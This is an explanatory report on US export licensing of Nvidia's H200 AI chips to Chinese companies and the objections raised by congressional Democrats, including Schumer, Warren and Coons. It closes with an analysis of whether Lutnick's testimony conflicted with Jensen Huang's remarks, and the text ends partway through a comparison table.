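# Congressional Democrats' opposition to Nvidia H200 licenses for Chinese firms, May 2026

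## What is the H200, and how were Chinese firms cleared to buy it?

In May 2026, Democrats in the US Congress objected to the Commerce Department's decision to let about ten Chinese companies buy the H200, an artificial intelligence chip from the American company Nvidia. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the sales dangerous to the US lead in AI. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain testimony that seemed to conflict with remarks by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. No Chinese buyer had yet received an H200 under the new policy.

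### The chip and its neighbors

The H200 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centers for training, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. Nvidia announced the H200 on November 13, 2023. It belongs to the company's Hopper generation, as does the older H100.

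The H200 differs from the H100 in its memory. According to Nvidia's specifications, it has 141 gigabytes, nearly double the H100's, and moves data in and out at 4.8 terabytes per second, 1.4 times as fast. Both figures matter for inference. A language model generates its answer one fragment at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each fragment, so faster memory can speed up the answer. At one byte per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes, which nearly fills an H100 but only half fills an H200. The remaining memory limits how many requests the chip can process at once.

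Nvidia advertises that the H200 runs inference on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as the H100. A good part of that gain comes from the test conditions, because the H200 processed 32 requests at a time and the H100 only eight. For GPT-3, a larger model, Nvidia advertises inference 1.6 times as fast. It advertises no comparable gain in training.

Nvidia made the H20, which ranks below the H100, for the Chinese market by reducing the number of processing cores. The next generation, Blackwell, ranks above the H200, as SiliconANGLE's *Trump agrees to let Nvidia sell more powerful H200 GPUs* (2025) explains. This is why the H200 is often called Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* wrongly placed the H200 a step below the H100.

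### How an export license works

The United States controls exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. Congress gave the president this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on why BIS controls the item and where it is going, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The law also covers foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of US content, which is relevant to the H200 because it is made in Taiwan.

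An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS, which decides together with other agencies under a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, the agencies judge each application on its merits and can still refuse it. When BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

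Export licenses authorize the seller, so saying that Washington "cleared" Alibaba to buy H200s means that BIS allowed an exporter to sell them to Alibaba. The license does not require either side to complete the sale, so it is not evidence that any chips have been shipped.

### From the 2022 controls to Trump's announcement

The export controls on AI chips for China date from October 7, 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that it meant to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips with military applications. The controls covered the H100 and its predecessor, the A100.

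The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces how Nvidia then designed chips for China that stayed within the limits. The company first built the A800 and H800, slowing the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS rewrote its limits to cover a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control, and Nvidia responded with the H20. The H200, announced in the same weeks, exceeded the new limits, so BIS reviewed any application to send it to China under a presumption of denial.

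On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that even the H20 needed an export license, citing the risk that buyers would use it in, or divert it to, a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later officials said the requirement would hold for the "indefinite future", according to Nvidia's securities filing of April 2025. Nvidia's results for that quarter include a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

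About three months later, in July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. In August BIS approved sales of that chip and of the MI308, a comparable product from Nvidia's competitor Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds.

On December 8, 2025, President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200 to "approved customers in China", under conditions that protected national security, and that 25 percent would go to the United States. He also wrote that the Biden administration had forced companies to spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. The H20 was one such product, whereas the H200 is the same chip Nvidia sells to American customers. Fortune (2025) reported that the offer excluded Blackwell and its planned successor, Rubin. Trump did not say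 how many chips Nvidia could sell, and said the Commerce Department was still finalizing the details, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*.

### The rule of January 2026

Those details came five weeks later, on January 13, 2026, when BIS issued a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips bound for China or Macau. The rule took effect on January 15, when it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. BIS did not invite public comment first, and the 2018 law did not require it to. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, argued in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

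The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) first sets two technical limits. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance combines the number of operations per second with the length of the numbers the chip works on. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. BIS names AMD's MI325X as another chip within the limits. According to the rule's summary, the chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip to fall just below the limits, as it did with the A800.

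The exporter then has to make a series of certifications. They differ a good deal in how much they could actually constrain a sale.

The applicant discloses to BIS how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, gives the chip's specifications, and explains any changes to them since launch.

A license applicant must certify, with supporting data, that it will not fill any Chinese order that would delay an American customer's order for use in the United States. This covers every advanced chip the company makes, so a delay to US Blackwell orders would count against H200 exports. It must also show that the Chinese orders will not divert factory capacity anywhere in the world from similar or better chips for American users.

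BIS limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The regulation states this limit in processing performance and its introduction states it in units shipped, but the two are equivalent for a single model. The count runs from the chip's first shipment to American customers to the date of the application. If Nvidia had, hypothetically, delivered one million H200s to American customers for domestic use, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau. Because the American total is cumulative, the limit rises as American sales continue. The rule sets no limit for any one buyer.

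The applicant confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence uses or users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Companies on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign firms subject to special license requirements, may not take part in the transaction. None of these parties may have remote access to the chips.

A Chinese cloud company could buy H200s and rent them to a customer that BIS would never license. The buyer must therefore describe how it screens its customers, and the license applicant passes that description on to BIS.

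The applicant also submits a list of intended cloud customers that are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. The buyer and its cloud customers also may not give a barred party remote access to such a model.

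**Physical security.** The applicant describes how the buyer will guard the chips. BIS lays down no minimum standard in the rule.

Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, though it may test a sample rather than every chip. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. BIS's press release described the testing as verifying "performance and security", but the regulation requires the laboratory only to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect its 25 percent as an import tariff.

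If an exporter meets all of these requirements, BIS reviews the application case by case and can still deny it. Otherwise, the earlier presumption of denial applies. An applicant who has not yet supplied the certification can still get a case-by-case review by committing to supply it before the chips leave the country.

The larger weakness is that BIS depends on what the parties tell it. BIS can check Nvidia's count of its own American shipments. But when the exporter reports how a data center in China screens its cloud customers, it is largely relaying the buyer's account. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by whatever methods it sees fit, but it does not commit to inspections. The Congressional Research Service had noted a few months earlier that BIS had trouble inspecting licensed users in China.

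BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips above the two ceilings, H200s shipped from outside the United States, and exports to Chinese-owned companies in third countries. A Chinese firm that wanted H200s for a data center in Malaysia would therefore face a stricter policy than one that wanted them for Beijing. BIS did not address Chinese firms renting chips abroad until November 2026. It then imposed a license requirement on data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

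### The approvals come to light

David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on February 24, 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China under the rule, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to speed up the approvals.

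The buyers' names became public on May 14, 2026, when Reuters, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies. They included Alibaba, which runs online marketplaces and a large cloud business; Tencent, the games and messaging company; ByteDance, the developer of TikTok; and the online retailer JD.com. The department had also approved a handful of distributors, including the computer maker Lenovo and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn. Customers could buy from these distributors or directly from Nvidia. Two of the sources said each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips.

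Anonymous sources supplied nearly all of this information. The Commerce Department declined to comment, and Nvidia and the four named buyers did not respond. Only Lenovo confirmed on the record that it was "one of several companies approved to sell H200 in China" under Nvidia's export license.

Licensing records that Congress published six months later largely support this account. By then, BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Alibaba's share was 75,000, the figure Reuters had given, but Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000, as Inquisitr reported in *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS may have counted Tencent's subsidiaries as separate customers or approved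 more chips after May. It is therefore safer to treat 75,000 as the ceiling Reuters' sources described that spring than as a limit on what one corporate group could obtain.

None of the approved chips had arrived when the Democrats objected. Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, one of the sources told Reuters. Shipments had begun by July 14, when Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

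Reuters published its report while Trump and Huang were in Beijing for Trump's summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The White House had at first left Huang off its delegation. People in Washington saw that as an attempt to avoid a fight with Republicans who favor a hard line on China, according to The Next Web. On Tuesday, May 12, Trump changed course and called Huang, who boarded Air Force One during a refueling stop in Alaska. Nvidia already had the American licenses but lacked Beijing's consent for its customers to use them.

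## What did Schumer and other Democrats say against the sales?

On May 14, 2026, the day Reuters reported the approvals, Chuck Schumer wrote on X that it was "dangerous" to let China have such advanced American chips. He said the sales put at risk the US lead in AI, a contest he expected to shape the global economy for decades. Benzinga's *Chuck Schumer Says Trump's Plan To Sell AI Chips To Military-Linked Chinese* (2026) quotes these remarks and also reports that Schumer tied the buyers to Beijing's military ambitions.

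According to the Congressional Record (2026), Schumer used nearly the same words on the Senate floor that day, accusing Trump of "selling AI chips to Chinese companies that are linked to the Chinese military". He gave the chips one short paragraph in a speech that ranged from grocery prices to the war with Iran, and he named neither the H200 nor any of the buyers.

Those few lines contain three independent claims. The military link is a claim about particular companies. The warning of danger is wider, because Schumer spoke of giving access to "China", and it would apply even to a buyer with no military customers. He did not explain the danger in May, but five months earlier he had said that China would use H200s to strengthen its armed forces. His claim about the AI lead concerns competition, so it would count against a sale that helped Alibaba catch up with an American rival, even if Alibaba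 used the chip only for shopping software.

### The Democrats who objected

Schumer and other senior Democrats had been making this case since July 2025. Most of them were ranking members, the most senior minority-party members of their committees. The table lists the posts they held when they signed the letters and statements described below.

| Member | Post |
|---|---|
| Chuck Schumer, New York | Senate minority leader |
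| Elizabeth Warren, Massachusetts | Ranking member, Senate Banking Committee |
| Andy Kim, New Jersey | Ranking member, Senate Banking subcommittee on national security and international trade and finance |
| Jack Reed, Rhode Island | Ranking member, Senate Armed Services Committee |
| Mark Warner, Virginia | Vice chairman, Senate Intelligence Committee |
| Jeanne Shaheen, New Hampshire | Ranking member, Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
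| Chris Coons, Delaware | Ranking member, Senate Appropriations subcommittee on defense |
| Gregory Meeks, New York | Ranking member, House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, Illinois | Ranking member, House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party |

Warren and Meeks had the most direct standing, because their committees oversee export controls.

### The H20 letters of July 2025

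The Democrats first made most of their case about a weaker chip, the H20. After the administration reversed its position on that chip in July 2025, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks wrote to Lutnick on July 27. Warner, Schumer, Reed, Coons and Warren wrote to him the next day.

The five senators based their argument on China's shortage of computing power. In their letter, summarized in *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision to Resume AI Chip* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), they called limits on leading-edge chips "the defining barrier" to Chinese parity in AI. They accepted that the H20 differed in capability from chips like the H100, but objected that it could do things China's own chips could not. They expected it to help firms like Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek train large models and offer them through cloud services worldwide. By that standard, an American chip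 is worth withholding if it beats the Chinese alternative, even if it is not close to the best, so the same argument would apply with more force to the H200.

The senators also complained that the administration had not consulted Congress before giving up a security measure in trade talks. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks centered their whole letter on that complaint. Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the H20 restrictions as a "negotiating chip", and Lutnick had told CNBC that the reversal was connected to a deal on rare earth magnets, according to The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors*. The two representatives replied that this contradicted sworn testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS.

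They were also suspicious of the timing, because the reversal came days after Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration* (2025) warned that adversaries would expect Washington to back down on any policy "if the President gets pressured by the right corporate leader."

Shaheen sent her own letter on July 29. Shaheen (2025) wrote that the administration had eased the controls "seemingly without securing anything in return" on the same day that Beijing tightened its own export controls on electric vehicle battery technology. Her objection was at least partly to the terms, so better terms would have addressed some of it. They would not have satisfied Krishnamoorthi and Meeks, who thought that export controls should not be negotiable at all.

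The five senators and Shaheen wrote again in August, urging Trump to drop the fee deal with Nvidia and AMD, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Warn Trump AI Chip Deal with China Raises Legal* (2025). In October, before Trump met Xi Jinping, Schumer and Senator Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada led a letter from twelve Democrats. In the headline of their announcement, the Senate Democrats wrote that AI chips "Should Never Be A Bargaining Chip" with the Chinese Communist Party.

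### The reaction to the H200 announcement

Warren and Kim objected to H200 sales before Trump had announced them. News organizations reported in late November 2025 that the administration was considering the sales, and on December 3 the two senators urged Lutnick to drop the idea, in a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2025). They pointed out that the Justice Department had just charged people with trying to smuggle the same chips to China. They also raised a concern about supply that Schumer left out of his May post. Nvidia could make only so many advanced chips, they argued, so sales to China would come at the expense of American startups, universities and national laboratories.

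Hours before Trump's announcement on December 8, the Justice Department publicized another crackdown on H200 smuggling. The next day, Schumer criticized Trump by quoting the department's description of the chips as "the building blocks of AI superiority" and "integral to modern military applications", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision To Allow Sales*. He said that China would use the chips to strengthen its military and its technological edge, and that Trump was accepting this in return for a photo opportunity with Xi.

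Eight Democratic senators made the argument more fully in a joint statement that called the decision "a colossal economic and national security failure", according to *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump's U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*, from Senator Jack Reed's office. Reed, Coons, Shaheen, Warren and Kim signed it, along with Brian Schatz of Hawaii, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan.

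The senators argued that the H200 was "vastly more capable than anything China can make". They added that DeepSeek had recently named its lack of advanced American-designed chips as the biggest obstacle to competing with US companies. If chips are what Chinese developers lack most, and the main advantage American developers have over them, then selling chips gives that advantage away. The senators also went further than Schumer on military uses, predicting that the H200 would help China make its weapons more lethal and carry out more effective cyberattacks on American businesses and infrastructure.

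Reed called the decision transactional and faulted the administration for making it without a broader strategy for AI exports.

### Warren's questions for Lutnick and Huang

In a Senate floor speech on December 11, 2025, Warren called for Huang and Lutnick to testify, Alper (2025) reported for Reuters in *Democratic Senator calls on Nvidia CEO to testify on Trump's greenlight*. She also said that Trump might try to muzzle the Justice Department on smuggling.

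A day later she sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, also signed by Schumer, Kim, Bennet, Slotkin, Ron Wyden of Oregon and Tim Kaine of Virginia (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). The senators requested answers within a week. They asked how many H200s the administration planned to approve, how it would put American buyers first, how it would keep the chips from entities with links to China's military, and whether Lutnick would approve a license for DeepSeek. They also asked which departments had taken part in the decision, what position each had taken, and when Lutnick or other senior Commerce officials had met or spoken with Huang.

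The senators quoted Lutnick, who had said of the Chinese at his confirmation hearing, "stop using our tools to compete with us." The January BIS rule partly addressed the senators' concerns about volume and American buyers.

Much of the letter was about influence. The senators cited reports of a private meeting between Huang and Trump, personal lobbying by Huang, and a donation to the president's White House ballroom. They wrote of "the appearance of corruption and insider access" but did not claim to have evidence that Huang had bought the decision.

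Warren and Meeks then wrote to Kessler on December 22 that Trump's instruction to approve H200 licenses was part of "a deeply concerning pattern", according to Briceno (2025) in *Democrats warn Trump greenlighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*.

By March 16, 2026, the two had read the first H200 license that BIS issued to Nvidia. They said it highlighted the policy's risks, and they called for bipartisan legislation. Disclosure restrictions prevented them from describing what they had seen, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). Their statement therefore gave the public no way to judge whether their concerns were justified.

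Warren invited Huang to a Banking Committee hearing on AI on June 11, 2026, in a letter that the committee's Democrats announced in *Warren Calls on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang to Testify* (2026). He declined, and then had a private dinner with Republican senators. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators* quotes her as saying that he "can't find even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public". She wondered whether he had been lobbying senators to kill bills that would restrict his sales. Huang finally appeared before the committee on December 3, 2026.

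### What Democrats said around the Beijing summit

Democrats made their May 2026 statements shortly before and after Trump's meeting with Xi. The first was Coons's letter to Lutnick, released on May 5 (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). He wrote that selling to "any companies in China" was a serious risk because the Communist Party and the military exert control over the private sector. His objection is broader than Schumer's first claim, since in Coons's view it makes little difference which firms are on the list.

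In the days around the summit, Schumer warned that Trump would give too much away. On May 12 he listed chips and AI among the things the president "could sell out" for a deal, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. In another speech before the meeting, he said China would buy AI chips and semiconductor equipment "so they can catch up in the technology race", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Warning Trump Not To Sell America Out*. He called this a threat to American jobs and national security.

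After the summit, Shaheen and nine other Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee issued a joint statement. The others were Coons, Kaine, Schatz, Chris Murphy of Connecticut, Jeff Merkley of Oregon, Cory Booker of New Jersey, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, Tammy Duckworth of Illinois and Jacky Rosen of Nevada. The senators named two of the buyers, Alibaba and Tencent, and described them as "firms with direct ties to the Chinese military". They also said the administration was going beyond permitting the sales and appeared to be "actively encouraging" them.

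The same ten senators welcomed the news from the summit that the two governments would discuss how to keep the most advanced AI models away from non-state actors, and asked for a briefing. But they wrote that such talks could not become "a Trojan Horse for technological surrender."

That month, Warren's minority staff on the Senate Banking Committee published a report on the trip, *President Trump's Trip to China*, subtitled "A Corruption Tour Disguised as Diplomacy". They focused mainly on money, listing Huang's donations to Trump's inauguration and ballroom alongside his wish for approval to sell chips to China, and noting that Trump had bought between $1 million and $5 million of Nvidia stock. They put the potential value of the cleared sales at up to $26 billion. If ten companies each bought the 75,000 chips that Reuters' sources mentioned, that would be about $35,000 a chip.

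The staff also made security arguments. They wrote that the Pentagon described some of the reported buyers as "Chinese Military Companies". They also wrote that Admiral Samuel Paparo of US Indo-Pacific Command and General Joshua Rudd, the director of the National Security Agency, had publicly warned about selling advanced AI chips to China. Both officers spoke before the buyers' names came out, so their warnings were about the general policy.

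No Democrat in Congress appears to have defended the sales in public that month, but this is only weak evidence that the party was united. Across the letters and joint statements from July 2025 to May 2026 described above, 21 Democratic senators signed at least one, which is less than half of the party's Senate caucus. The others may have agreed but seen no need to sign, or may not have had a settled view. Those who did speak differed in emphasis. Warren focused on Huang's access to Trump, Coons on the Chinese Communist Party's hold over Chinese business, and Schumer on the race with China.

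### Republicans who made the same case

The best-known Republican critic of the sales was John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP, where Krishnamoorthi was the senior Democrat. He wrote to Lutnick about the H20 on July 18, 2025, ten days before the five Democratic senators did. His argument was much the same as theirs. The H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, especially in memory, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review*. The committee had earlier concluded that such chips were instrumental in DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1.

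When Trump announced the H200 policy, Moolenaar repeated the objection, posting that the Communist Party would use the chips to "strengthen its military capabilities and totalitarian surveillance". Reed's office quoted the post with approval. Moolenaar's committee also posted that China was "far behind the United States in chips that power the AI race", according to Fox Business' *Schumer accuses Trump of 'selling out America' after greenlighting Nvidia AI chip*.

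On December 12, the day Warren sent her twelve questions, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) sent Lutnick its own letter. Unlike Schumer, the committee argued that progress in AI depends on "aggregate computing power" and not on the theoretical efficiency of each chip. On that view, it is little comfort that the H200 is a generation behind Blackwell, because a Chinese company could compensate by buying more chips.

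Other Republicans agreed to varying degrees. Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Coons submitted a resolution calling on the government to keep the most advanced chips from China and give American allies priority access. Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar cosponsored it, according to techyes' *Senate resolution trump us ai technology china*. Josh Hawley of Missouri was milder, although he had introduced a bill to ban exports of AI technology to China. He called the H20 decision "not my favorite thing" and began talking about controls on data centers instead, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025).

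In his December speech, Schumer said that people on both sides of the aisle were aghast, then shortly afterward asked, "Where is the outrage from my Republican colleagues?" Looking at whom each party blamed helps reconcile the two remarks. Moolenaar, a Republican, took his objections to the Commerce Department, whereas Schumer accused the president of selling out the country "for his own ego and his own gain."

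When Schumer, Warren and Kim held a news conference during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, White House spokesperson Kush Desai countered that "these same Democrats" had done nothing while the Biden administration let critical technologies flow overseas. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) confirms that the Biden administration had also allowed Nvidia to sell certain chips in China.

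The parties agreed more on related bills. Cotton's proposal to track the location of advanced chips had strong bipartisan support, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar version 42–0. Schumer and Kim worked with Republicans Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Jim Risch of Idaho on a bill about chipmaking equipment. These measures deal with smuggling and China's ability to make its own chips. A member could vote for both and still think BIS was right to license the H200, so they are poor evidence of how many Republicans opposed the sales.

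Republican criticism sharpened in November 2026, after allegations about Huang's relationship with a woman suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that senior lawmakers of both parties pressed for tighter chip controls. Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on November 23 after a brief absence. The next day Schumer accused him of breaking export control law, which he called "the equivalent of selling rocket engines to the Soviets" during the Space Race. This was a new charge, since in May Schumer had objected to sales that the government had licensed.

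McCormick responded that Congress should find out what had happened and then strengthen the controls. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota, another Republican senator, said that "we might even have to put a babysitter on Jensen Huang", according to AsiaOne's *Schumer accuses Nvidia CEO of violating US export control law* (2026).

Republicans were among Huang's toughest questioners when he testified on December 3. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the committee's chairman, opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized", and Warren asked why the government had let Huang put it at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Katie Britt of Alabama suggested that Huang's mistakes came from arrogance, and Ricketts questioned his credibility (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang told Scott that he believed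 people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the export controls.

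## Did Lutnick's testimony contradict Jensen Huang?

Howard Lutnick's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on April 22, 2026, mostly did not contradict Jensen Huang's March 17 remarks to reporters, because the two men were talking about different stages of a sale. Coons based his letter on these two statements and wrote that they appeared to contradict each other. The one apparent conflict is over whether Beijing had agreed to let the chips in, and it is not certain what Huang said about that.

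### What Huang told reporters on March 17

Huang spoke to the press for nearly two hours that Tuesday, during Nvidia's annual developer conference in San Jose, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reveals chip sales in China are about to* (2026). At a similar session in January, he had said he was still waiting for purchase orders from China. This time he said, "We've been licensed for many customers in China for H200," and added that Nvidia had "received purchase orders from many customers" and was "in the process of restarting our manufacturing," according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China*.

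*Nvidia Fires Up H200 AI Chip Production for China* (Kanchwala, 2026) has the longest version of the quotation, in which Huang also calls this "new news" and says the situation is "different than it was two weeks ago or three weeks ago".

Huang did not say in these remarks whether he meant licenses from Washington, permission from Beijing or both. In *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs*, Tom's Hardware, which attended the session, took him to mean American licenses. That is the more natural reading, since "licensed" is the usual word for BIS approval.

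In late February, Nvidia told investors that it held a single US license, for a small number of chips (Eastland and King, *Nvidia CEO says company firing up H200 production for China*). If BIS issued more licenses in the following weeks, that alone could explain Huang's reference to "many customers".

But Beijing may also have changed its position. Freifeld, Cherney and Mo reported for Reuters that day that, according to a source, Nvidia had now received licenses from Beijing for many customers. They also cited a CNBC report that Huang had told the network Nvidia had clearance from both the United States and China. This is the best evidence that Huang himself claimed to have Beijing's permission, but it is a paraphrase and leaves open whether he meant final permission to import the chips or something more provisional.

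Other informed sources were less sure that China had approved the purchases. A source at a Chinese company told Freifeld and colleagues that Nvidia had said the company could now place orders, but the source did not know whether the Chinese government had given final approval. China's embassy in Washington said it was "not aware of the specifics". The same evening, Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026) still described China's acceptance of the chips as an open question.

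Some outlets conflated the two sets of claims. Kanchwala wrote that Huang had confirmed clearance by both countries, but the supporting quote mentions neither government. Readers could easily conclude that Huang had announced Beijing's approval at the press session.

### What Lutnick told the senators on April 22

Lutnick appeared before the Senate Appropriations subcommittee that handles the Commerce Department's budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *A Review of the President’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists him as the only witness. Rev's transcript, *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*, shows that the senators spent most of the hearing on broadband, fisheries and weather forecasting, and only a few minutes on chips.

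Jeanne Shaheen raised the subject first, asking Lutnick to assure the subcommittee that the administration would stop chip sales that would help China modernize its military. He did not give that assurance. He spoke of a "delicate balance" in the relationship with China and said the United States was not selling its best chips "under any circumstance", since the chips at issue were older than Blackwell. Then he said, "I would tell you they have not bought any as of today."

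Shaheen, out of time, urged Lutnick to look at the intelligence, which she said did not match his account of what the United States was selling. In the transcript, his denial comes before this remark. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026) reverses the order, making him seem to deny an intelligence report of actual exports. Shaheen appears to have been disputing his description of the chips as second-rate, and she did not say that any had reached China.

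About 25 minutes later, Coons asked how many H200s the department had licensed for export, how many more it intended to license, and why Lutnick was confident that chips sold to a company like Alibaba would not reach the Chinese military.

Lutnick said that the H200 was not a Blackwell chip. Coons interrupted to say that it was still far better than anything China could otherwise get. Lutnick then said that Chinese cloud companies wanted to buy the chips but that their central government "has not let them as of yet", because it was trying to keep investment focused on its own industry. He added, "So we have not sold them chips as of yet." Coons asked him to confirm that no H200s had been sold to companies affiliated with China. Lutnick replied, "That's my understanding as I sit here with you today." Coons called this encouraging and said he hoped the administration would reverse its decision.

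Lutnick had not answered any of Coons's three original questions. He gave no number of licensed chips and never said that his department had issued a license. He implied that it had by presenting Beijing as the remaining obstacle, which could only be true if Washington had already agreed. Nvidia had disclosed its first license in February, and Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks had read one by mid-March, so it was not in dispute that licenses existed.

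The number of chips mattered more. Nvidia had spoken of "small amounts", but Eastland and King reported in March that officials were considering a limit of 75,000 chips per customer and a total of up to one million. Coons could not tell from Lutnick's testimony which was closer to the truth.

Lutnick's account of Beijing's decision may have been secondhand, which would explain why he twice called it his "understanding". Later in the hearing, Chris Van Hollen asked him about a suspended rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using subsidiaries to get around export controls. Lutnick replied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led on trade with China, and that "I focus on the rest of the world." But his own department issued the export licenses, so he could have supplied that figure, if not at the hearing then in writing afterward.

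### Coons's letter

According to *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), Coons gave Lutnick a week to say how many H200s the department had licensed for export to China, how many more it planned to license, and how many had been shipped. The first two questions repeated ones he had asked at the hearing, and the third replaced his question about Alibaba and the military.

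The published text of Coons's letter is undated, but he probably wrote it on April 30, which would have made the reply due on May 7. He asked for the number of chips shipped "as of today", which his office's summary gives as "as of April 30". Bloomberg's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) gives the same cutoff.

Coons wrote only that the two accounts "appear to contradict" each other, and he did not accuse Lutnick of lying. But he overstated what each man was known to have said. He wrote that Lutnick had acknowledged licensing the exports, which Lutnick had only implied. He also wrote that Huang had told "a group of reporters" that Nvidia had the necessary approvals from both governments. CNBC attributed that claim to Huang, but it does not appear in the quotations from the press session published by Axios, Reuters and others.

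His case for a contradiction depends on that sentence. Without it, he has only Huang's statement that Nvidia had licenses, orders and a factory schedule, and Lutnick's statement that no chips had been sold, which could both be true.

### Comparing the two accounts

A sale of H200s to China involves a US license, permission from the Chinese government, a purchase order, manufacture and shipment, though not necessarily in that order. A Chinese company can place an order before its government has decided, and Nvidia can fill some orders from stock. Kanchwala cites reports that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock and Chinese orders for more than two million.

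| Step | Huang, March 17 | Lutnick, April 22 |
|---|---|---|
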